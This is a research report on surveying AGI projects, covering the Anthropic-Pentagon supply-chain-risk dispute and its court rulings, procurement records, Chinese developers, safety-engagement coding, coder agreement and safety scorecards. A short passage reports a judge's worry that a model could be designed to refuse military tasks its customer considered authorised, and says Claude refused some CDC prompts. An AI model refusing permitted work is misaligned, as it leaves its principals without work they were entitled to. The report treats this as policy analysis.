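xAI's entry also depends on the choice between project and company. SpaceX was launching military satellites years before it absorbed xAI, so a survey of parent companies would record a much older and larger tie. Elon Musk has a personal one as well. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up an advisory project on future military technology in September 2026, with Musk as one of its leaders. Three watchdog groups have sued over its secrecy. Advice of this kind could affect what the military buys, but it has no place on a scale of uses, so a survey should record it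 separately.

### Anthropic's contract and its refusal

Anthropic has one of the best-documented military ties of the six, and has also refused the Pentagon more publicly than the others. In a statement of 27 February 2026, Anthropic said it was the first frontier developer to put models on the US government's classified networks and had supported the military since June 2024. An appeals court order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also dates the first use of Claude in connection with military operations to 2024.

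*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the department gave it a top secret facility clearance while these limits were in place.

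The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services through a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that required an "any lawful use" clause.

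Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models might remove the objection to weapons, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

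The department argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide among lawful uses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

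Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Michael still had a point, because if the military needs a supplier's consent for an exception, the supplier has a veto, even if only over two uses it declared in advance.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

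Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO Stands Firm Against Pentagon AI Demands* quotes him as saying that the two uses had never been part of the company's contracts with the department. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

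OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. In a leaked memorandum to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" with the department "safety theater". The two companies claimed fairly similar limits, so a survey that recorded only their public statements could have given them the same code. A coder would need the text of both contracts to find out whether the limits were equally binding.

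#### Two laws and two rulings

In early March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged that designation in California, and on 27 August Lin ruled largely in its favour. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process.

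Several facts weighed against the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product:

- Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
- The department and cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it.
- On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close here".

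The second law is 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) contests the designation under that law in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

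ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without having hostile intentions.

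Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to an ABC News report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "supply chain risk", since the majority's could cover any contractor whose product has limits the government dislikes.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Lin found that Anthropic could do nothing to a model after delivery, while Katsas was concerned with how Anthropic might build a model beforehand. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, and in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. A survey should therefore record contractual limits separately from limits built into a model. The military can break a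 contractual limit without the developer knowing, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department.

#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

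Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms would rule out much more military work than the two prohibitions in Lin's account. He may have meant Anthropic's commercial terms, but he did not say so. Lin's account rests on undisputed facts and is better evidence of what Anthropic refused in the negotiations.

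The same article, citing CNBC, says the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces had also used it in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Both accounts are second-hand, so the table uses the court's finding about operations from 2024 onwards.

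Under the 2020 rule, Anthropic would be a "yes" in both January and November 2026, even though it was a supplier with a top secret clearance in January and a supplier that the Pentagon had blacklisted by November.

### Reading a procurement record

The Pentagon publishes a short notice of each contract worth $7.5 million or more. Its notice for OpenAI, from 16 June 2025, contains most of what a coder can expect to find:

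| Entry | What the notice gives | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | Subsidiaries may not appear in a search for the parent |
| Type | Prototype "other transaction agreement" | Many ordinary procurement rules do not apply |
| Value | $200 million | This is a ceiling |
| Committed at signing | $1,999,998 | Later payments appear elsewhere, if at all |
| Purpose | Prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" | The wording could cover levels 2 to 5 |
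| Expected end | July 2026 | The parties may extend it or stop early |

The money committed when OpenAI's award was signed was about 1% of the award's ceiling. If the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI had started at the same rate, the initial commitments to all four companies would have totalled about $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million. Press reports often miss this difference. CDO Magazine's *DOD CDAO Partners with AI Firms to Tackle National Security Risks* (2025) reported that the department was providing the four companies with $200 million each. OpenAI's award also appears in both the June notice and the July announcement, so a coder could mistakenly count it twice.

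Subcontracts are harder to trace. A company that sells the military a finished system may have built it partly with another developer's model, and the contract notice need not mention that model. The public databases include some information on subcontracts, but mostly on those signed directly with the main contractor.

Cloud resale makes military ties even harder to detect. If a military unit already has an account with a cloud provider, it may be able to use a new model without a new contract, and the payment will appear under the provider's name. Claude Gov reached the department this way, through partner platforms. A coder who looked only for direct awards would have dated Anthropic's military tie to July 2025, about a year after the military began using its models.

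Classified work may leave no public record, or only a general one. The May 2026 release disclosed that eight companies had agreements for classified networks, but not which tasks the models perform. In her letter, Warren criticises how little the department has told Congress and the public about this.

Other documents can fill some of the gaps. Security authorisations show what sort of data a product may handle. In June 2025, for example, Claude received approval for the most sensitive unclassified government work. Lawsuits can reveal far more, including emails, draft terms and usage policies. Anthropic's row in the table is more detailed than the others mainly because Anthropic sued, so a developer with deeper ties and no dispute could easily look less involved.

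### Chinese developers

Procurement records are also the main public source on Chinese military AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET searched about 66,000 purchase records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They identified 273 suppliers, of which only about 8% were on US export-control or sanctions lists. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul and colleagues, examined nearly 3,000 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies with no obvious background in defence.

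These studies are good evidence that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of companies, but weaker evidence about the developers of China's leading models. Much of what the PLA buys comes from smaller firms that assemble systems from other companies' products, and the PLA, like other militaries, keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices.

Open weights make the notices harder to interpret. If a PLA unit invites bids for a system that runs on DeepSeek's model, the winning contractor can download the weights for free and run them on its own servers without contacting DeepSeek, whose licence allows use for any purpose. The military would then be using DeepSeek's technology without DeepSeek necessarily collaborating with it. DeepSeek would be collaborating if it sold the system itself, adapted the model for the unit or sent engineers to help.

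In June 2025 Reuters reported a stronger allegation from a senior US official, who said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and that its name appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The mentions could result from collaboration or from contractors simply downloading the model. The claim of willing support, if true, would establish collaboration, but the official did not publish the evidence for it.

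In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had used one of Meta's early Llama models to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited this, and the company said the use was unauthorised. A coder should not record Meta as a supplier to the PLA and, for the same reason, should not record DeepSeek as one merely because its name appears in tenders. The 2020 survey followed the same principle with HTM, the open-source project in the Air Force student's thesis.

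The US government has also listed or accused several other Chinese developers, each of which denied the charge:

| Developer | US action or allegation | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Defence department lists it as a Chinese military company (January 2025) | It is not a military company or supplier (January 2025) |
| Zhipu | Commerce department restricts exports to it for aiding military modernisation (January 2025) | The decision has no factual basis (January 2025) |
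| Alibaba | White House memorandum alleges that it helped the Chinese military target the United States (November 2025) | The claims are false (November 2025) |

A listing shows that a government judged a company to fall under a particular law. The law on Chinese military companies covers direct military ties and "military-civil fusion contributors", a category that can include companies with certain links to state research programmes, so a listed company may have no known contract with the PLA. Such judgements can also be wrong. The Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021, partly because its founder had received a state award, and removed it that May after a US judge found the evidence too weak. Coders who would not treat the Pentagon's label for Anthropic as proof of sabotage should be equally careful with its labels for Chinese companies.

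Company denials are weak evidence too, because a company can lose foreign customers and investors after a listing. American developers, by contrast, often advertise defence work, since it can win them further contracts and political goodwill at home. A survey based on public statements will therefore tend to find clear ties in the United States and unclear ones in China, even if the real ties are similar.

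A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so some analysts argue that the distinction between use and collaboration matters little in China. The law is a good reason to expect that a Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse a request, but its existence does not show that the state has used it. American developers can face compulsion as well, as Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act shows. But Anthropic could refuse in public and sue, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same.

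On the scale above, DeepSeek would get an entry for military use of its weights by others, and its own collaboration would be listed as "alleged, unspecified". The entries for Tencent, Zhipu and Alibaba would record both the allegation and the denial and leave the level unspecified. Assigning a number would suggest knowledge that the public evidence does not provide.

### Arguments for and against military ties

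A high level on the scale does not necessarily count against a developer. Governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and many people who worry about AI would still want a democracy's armed forces to have better systems than an aggressor's. Some military work is also clearly protective. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity in April 2026, US agencies discussed using it to find and repair software flaws. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, began deploying Mythos a few weeks after the department blacklisted Anthropic.

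Military ties might also make AI development safer. A developer that supplies an army can put limits in the contract and use its own tests to explain where a model is likely to fail. Armed forces also test models before using them in operations, which may expose faults that other customers would miss.

Anthropic's experience weakens the argument about limits. It kept its two prohibitions for well over a year, but Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within about two months of the break, the department had agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use". A supplier's limits seem to bind a military only while the military has no good alternative. Insisting on limits can also be expensive. Anthropic says the exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business. It could still raise more than $80 billion on the stock market in November 2026,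 but a smaller developer might have given in.

The main argument against military ties is that they could intensify competition between states. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*. If military contracts make American and Chinese developers regard each other as enemies, *e* rises and safety falls. Defenders of the contracts can reply that if military money helps a careful leader pull further ahead, Δ rises and the leader can take more precautions. Which effect is larger depends on whether the money goes to the leader and whether its rivals respond with military programmes. A survey of contracts could help answer both questions.

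Critics also object to particular uses, above all autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, whoever the supplier is. They care less about how much a developer earns from the military than about which uses it permits. A large contract for office software might concern them less than a small one for choosing targets, so the scale keeps the level of a tie separate from the amount of money.

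## Classifying engagement with safety from published statements

Most of the 2020 survey's evidence about safety comes from the projects themselves, whereas governments keep records of military contracts. Fitzgerald and colleagues read websites, papers and interviews, and classed 18 of the 72 projects as active on AGI safety, 12 as moderate, four as dismissive and 38 as unspecified.

### The four categories

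- **Active:** the project makes dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- **Moderate:** it acknowledges safety issues but makes no dedicated effort.
- **Dismissive:** it argues that concerns about AGI safety are incorrect or misguided.
- **Unspecified:** the available sources did not allow a judgement.

Each project gets only one category, so the coders needed a rule for mixed evidence. A project that works on safety and also disputes the risk is classified as active, while one that acknowledges the risk and also disputes it is classified as moderate. The team explains that a project may accept some safety issues and reject others that outsiders have raised.

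The coders classed Susaro, a small American company, as active on safety because its website promises to build in so much safety that its systems could hardly become unfriendly. Its leader, Richard Loosemore, had also written in 2014 that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was logically incoherent, but that statement does not affect the totals. The count of four dismissive projects is therefore a minimum. It would be six with Susaro and Monad, another American company, whose founder thought safety needed no attention if the AGI was properly created. The coders took him to mean that a proper design would have to be safe, and classed Monad as moderate.

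A survey could avoid this problem by recording what a project does about safety separately from what it thinks of the risk.

### The results by institution and goal

The table applies the 2020 rules to all three sets of projects. The last two rows are worst-case bounds, counting every unspecified project first as not engaged and then as engaged.

| | 2017, as first found | 2017, as corrected | 2020 |
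|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Lowest share active or moderate | 38% | 39% | 42% |
| Highest share active or moderate | 96% | 94% | 94% |

The bounds for 2020 are 30/72 and 68/72. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that a larger share of projects was active or moderate in 2020 than on the original 2017 list. The rise came entirely from the moderate category, which grew from 9% to 17%, while the active share fell from 29% to 25%.

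Of the 42 projects based purely at companies, 19 (45%) were active or moderate in their engagement with safety, compared with five of the 13 purely academic projects (38%) and three of the four pure nonprofits. Eleven of the 20 projects with only humanitarian goals were active or moderate, as were four of the 11 with only intellectual goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues interpret these figures as reflecting their two clusters of engaged companies and unengaged academic projects.

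The difference between companies and universities is too small to show which group was more engaged with safety. One additional engaged academic project would have closed the gap, and the worst-case bounds on the share of engaged projects overlap, at 45% to 90% for companies and 38% to 100% for universities. Counting only active projects puts the academic ones ahead. All four dismissive projects were companies, and three of them stated humanitarian goals, so projects that wanted to benefit humanity were not always concerned about AGI.

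### What the coders accepted as active

The strongest cases of engagement include OpenAI and DeepMind. The coders cite their joint research on long-term safety, especially a 2017 project on learning from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one, and the program learned from their choices. The project was technical work on getting a system to do what people want, and it took staff and money.

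GoodAI, a Czech company, reported having a dedicated safety team. Several academic projects had published on safety. The LIDA group, for example, had written about how hard it is to define human ethics precisely enough to program, and Pei Wang had written about managing the motivations of his system, NARS, so that it would not get out of control.

The evidence for other active projects is much thinner:

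- **Cyc.** Lucid AI, the company's commercial partner, advertised that its system gives logical reasons for and against each conclusion, which experts can check. Being able to inspect a system's reasoning could help with safety, but Lucid offered it as a reason for customers to trust the product.
- **Cognitive Science & Solutions.** This small American company described its AI on its website as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. The entry cites nothing else.
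- **FLOWERS.** The French robotics project had explored safety in interactions between humans and robots, in a paper from 2011. A robot that moves safely around people is useful, but this is a different problem from controlling an AGI.
- **Vicarious.** The American company said it would address many safety issues as it developed its products, which is a promise about the future.
- **OpenCog.** The project expected its AGI to behave more ethically than any human, and said that nothing in its design work had weakened this belief.

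A project can therefore be coded "active" for a research programme or for a single line on its home page. Judging by the entries, only seven of the 18 active projects had published research on AGI safety or assigned staff to it: OpenAI, DeepMind, GoodAI, AERA, Leabra, LIDA and NARS. Requiring such research or staff would cut the active share from 25% to about 10%.

The stricter rule would also widen the academic projects' lead. Four of the seven are academic, so the purely academic figure would stay at four of 13 (31%), while the purely corporate one would fall from nine of 42 (21%) to two (5%). The stricter rule favours universities, because academics publish papers as part of their job while a company may keep its safety work internal. But companies have more reason to write slogans, so a rule that accepts slogans is biased in their favour.

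As with military ties, the coders set no age limit on the evidence. They counted a paper by Wang from 2012, for example, so a project could be classed as active on safety in 2020 even if the person behind it had stopped working on safety years earlier.

### Similar evidence in different categories

The definitions are clear enough on paper, but the coders did not always apply them evenly.

| Project | Evidence in the entry | Category |
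|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Science & Solutions | Calls its AI trustworthy, explainable and reliable | Active |
| Mauhn | States a focus on ethics and safety in its motto | Moderate |
| Mind Simulation | Lists "friendliness" among its main principles | Unspecified |
| Brain Simulator II | Its creator wrote a book chapter on threats from AGI | Moderate |
| DeepBrainz | Says AI should be robust and operate as intended | Moderate |

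Cognitive Science & Solutions, Mauhn and Mind Simulation each offered only a few reassuring words, but the report put them in three different categories. Brain Simulator II received a lower rating than Cognitive Science & Solutions, even though its creator, Charles Simon, wrote a whole chapter and Cognitive Science & Solutions offered only four adjectives. According to the report's results, DeepBrainz, like Brain Simulator II, presented a thorough discussion of long-term risks, but its entry cites only one general sentence.

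In another case, the same researcher's work counted differently for two projects. The coders classed AERA, an Icelandic project, as active, citing a 2016 paper on keeping an AGI safe while it improves itself. The paper's lead author, Bas Steunebrink, co-founded the Swiss company NNAISENSE and is its director of AGI. He had also proposed a research project on the safety of AI that learns from experience. The coders classed NNAISENSE as moderate. They may have thought that his work belonged to AERA, or that a proposal did not yet count as an effort, but the entry gives no reason.

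The treatment of Microsoft is uneven too. The coders rated Maluuba, a Montréal company Microsoft had bought, as moderate, citing Microsoft's role in founding the Partnership on AI, much as they had credited CommAI with Facebook's role. They rated Microsoft Research AI as unspecified and did not mention the partnership in its entry. One group at that laboratory paid extensive attention to safety, but the coders discounted this because it concerned aircraft, not AGI. By the same reasoning, FLOWERS should not have been rated active for its work on robots.

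The dismissive category combines two quite different opinions. Jeff Hawkins, who leads Numenta's HTM project, wrote in 2015 that he did not see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity". Cerenaut, an Australian company, was not worried about runaway AI either, but in its blog post it mainly argued that groups campaigning about distant existential risks may do harm by drawing attention away from damage that AI was already causing. Its concerns included job loss, racial profiling and misinformation.

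A regulator might find Cerenaut quite willing to accept rules on present harms, but Hawkins's view gives no reason to expect the same of Numenta. The founder of Core AI, another Australian company, also seemed to care more about near-term risks, but she acknowledged risks from future AGI, so her project counts as moderate. Cerenaut might have moved up a category if its blog had included one sentence acknowledging those future risks.

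### Whether projects were neglecting safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that the data are "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety". Elsewhere in the report, they make the more careful claim that a clear majority of projects had no *identifiable* engagement with safety. This is correct, since the 38 unspecified and four dismissive projects make up 58% of the list. In the executive summary, they write less carefully that most projects were not adequately addressing safety. They add in GCRI's online summary that many projects were active on safety.

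The stronger claims rest on the assumption that projects with no published statement on safety were neglecting it. The survey's overview diagram also places all 38 unspecified projects under "not engaged on safety". The codes show only that between 6% and 58% of projects were dismissive of safety or did nothing about it, depending on what the unspecified projects were doing.

Some projects with no published statements about safety probably did care about it. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog is classified as active on safety, but his SingularityNET is classified as unspecified. Wang's NARS is also active, while ANSNA, by his research assistant Patrick Hammer, is unspecified. Fitzgerald and colleagues think it may be "quite likely" that many projects had unpublished safety concerns, because projects often shared researchers, funders and institutions. This is hard to reconcile with data that strongly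 suggest neglect of safety.

A lack of published statements is better evidence about safety engagement than about military ties, because a company may have good reasons to hide a defence contract but has little reason to hide an interest in safety. The coders also sometimes accepted a single sentence as evidence of engagement. A well-funded project with a detailed website and nothing on AGI safety was therefore probably not doing much about it. The inference is weaker for hobbyists who published very little on any subject, and half of the 38 unspecified projects were in the smallest size category.

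An "unspecified" rating can also mean that the coders missed something. The first survey wrongly gave Leabra this rating because the coders had overlooked a 2017 paper in which researchers on the project offered early ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. The category thus includes projects that published nothing, projects whose statements nobody found, and projects whose statements the coders thought too vague or off the subject. Only seven of the 38 entries have a note explaining the judgement on safety.

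The other categories are prone to different errors:

- "Active" mostly overstates, because saying that a product is safe costs almost nothing.
- "Moderate" can be wrong in either direction. It may hide real work, as perhaps at NNAISENSE, or give credit for very little, as with Monad.
- "Dismissive" can turn one leader's opinion into the position of a whole team, some of whom may be working on safety anyway.

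Calling a project neglectful also implies that it had safety concerns to address. ACT-R's researchers were modelling human cognition, and Blue Brain was simulating part of a mouse's brain. A safety programme may have seemed pointless to them, and perhaps it was. Fitzgerald and colleagues would reply that every project on the list could contribute to AGI, which would have large consequences if anyone built it. That is a good argument for paying some attention to safety, but a weak one for expecting as much effort from a cognitive scientist as from OpenAI.

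Larger projects were more likely to be active on safety. Three of the six largest (DeepMind, OpenAI and Vicarious) were active, and the other three (Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and Microsoft Research AI) were classed as unspecified. Active projects made up 25% of the list but employed about 38% of the field's staff, based on the same rough staff numbers as before for each size category. Most of those people were presumably not working on safety.

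The conclusion about neglect is probably right, but the active projects are more persuasive evidence for it than the 38 silent ones. The coders were looking for signs of safety work and accepted even weak ones, yet only seven of 72 entries cite research or dedicated staff. Some work was surely private, but it would have to have been very common to change that conclusion.

### Testing whether coders agree

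Many of these judgements could have gone another way, so it would help to know how often a second coder would have made the same ones. This is called inter-coder agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two coders choose the same category, but that can be misleadingly high, because two people who guessed at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

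κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance.

Suppose Mia and Tom read about the same 40 projects and independently decide which ones are active on safety.

| | Tom: active | Tom: not active | Total |
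|---|---|---|---|
| Mia: active | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Mia: not active | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

They agree on 6 + 26 = 32 projects, so *p*ₒ = 32/40 = 0.80. Each calls a quarter of the projects active. By chance, both would say "active" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the projects and "not active" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so *p*ₑ = 0.625. Therefore

κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47.

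The two raters agreed on 80% of the projects, but their kappa of 0.47 is only "moderate" on a widely used (and somewhat arbitrary) scale. Kappa is no higher because, as the table shows, they agreed on just six of the 14 projects that at least one of them called active.

The problem is worse for rare categories. Suppose Mia and Tom each call four of 72 projects dismissive, and two of those projects are on both lists. They agree on 68 of the 72, or 94%, but kappa is again about 0.47.

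The 2020 report's account of its methods describes no test of whether different coders would agree, though Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that coders might get somewhat different results when judging whether published code relates to AGI. Baum wrote the 2017 survey alone, and neither its abstract nor Baum's online summary mentions a second coder. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the safety figures depend on who did the coding.

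Agreement was probably weakest on the border between active and moderate engagement, where the report contradicts itself about Leabra, so the total of 30 engaged projects is probably more reliable than the split into 18 and 12.

Testing the coding would take fairly little work, because the appendices cite the evidence for most of the codes. A second coder could read the cited pages without seeing the original classifications and classify each project again. This would test judgement but not the search for evidence, and the mistake about Leabra came from missing a paper. To test the search as well, the second coder would have to start with only the project's name. Even a high kappa would not show that the classification rule was good, since both coders could count a slogan as a dedicated effort.

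### The 46 changed codes

The list of codes that changed between the two editions is the closest thing to a check. The table shows which attributes the 46 changes affected.

| Attribute | Project changed | Method changed | Error corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner countries | 9 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Size | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stated goals | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Type of institution | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
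| Military connections | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Engagement on safety | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Lead country | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Source code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 22 | 18 | 6 | 46 |

The total seems to count one change twice, because SingularityNET's lead country was revised due to both a change in method and new information. The entries show only 45 separate changes, or one in eight of the 360 codes for the 45 original projects, which have eight codes each.

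The six corrections are less than 2% of the 360 codes, but this is not an estimate of the survey's error rate. Baum worked on both editions, and the team knew the earlier codes when revising them, so it was more likely to notice a missing paper than to question a judgement it had already made.

All four changes to the safety codes were upgrades. Cyc and Leabra went from unspecified to active, NNAISENSE from unspecified to moderate, and Vicarious from moderate to active. This may reflect growing interest in safety, but the coding rule also makes upgrades more likely than downgrades, because a new statement can raise a project's category and old statements still count if the coders can find them. The 39 projects new in 2020 have not had even this limited check.

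## Scoring safety practice in detail

The 2020 survey gave each project a single safety code. Later scorecards assess a few large developers on dozens of questions, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release and whether staff have a safe way to report a danger. Three of these scorecards grade safety practice, while Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades disclosure.

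| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| What it scores | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 criteria in four dimensions | Seven categories |
| Evidence | Public record and a questionnaire | Published safety frameworks | Public record |
| Weights | Left to reviewers within each domain | Fixed | Fixed |
| Best score | C+ (Anthropic) | 34% (Anthropic) | 27% (Anthropic) |
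| Last known update | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2025 |

Nobody has scored a long list of projects in this much detail. The AI Safety Index requires evidence on 333 combinations of indicator and developer (37 × 9), and covering all 72 projects on the 2020 list would have required 2,664. Many of the indicators would also not apply to a lone programmer with a GitHub page, who has no board and no employees to protect. Of the nine developers in the index, only OpenAI, DeepMind and (through CommAI) Meta were on the 2020 list. The scorecards therefore don't show how small start-ups or university groups treat safety.

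### How the AI Safety Index works

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026. Its staff and reviewers produce the grades in four steps:

1. The staff choose developers with highly capable models, using a public leaderboard called Arena, and make sure that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one. DeepSeek was outside the top ten in April 2026, but they kept it for one more edition.
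2. They collect evidence, in this case up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each developer 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each developer a letter grade per domain. Not every expert grades every domain.
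4. The staff average the experts' grades within each domain, and then average the six domains. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F nothing.

The domains differ in size:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers.
- **Current harms** (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use, among other things.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers a developer's written policy for managing severe risks.
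- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10) covers published documents, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying.

Reviewers may weigh the indicators within a domain as they like, but every domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighs the indicators in each domain equally, the three on whistleblowing make up 3/4 × 1/6 = 12.5% of the overall score, and the one on military use makes up 1/9 × 1/6 ≈ 1.9%. Whistleblowing then counts almost seven times as much as military use because of how many indicators share each domain, and the institute gives no reason for thinking that it matters that much more.

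### Results by developer

The table gives the overall scores from the last two editions and the domain grades from the latest one. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
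| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
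| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letters appear to round down. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, and OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. (The institute's text calls OpenAI's grade a C+ at one point, but the C in its table fits the score.)

Reviewers found serious gaps even among the leaders. For the models the index covered, no developer had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing a model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

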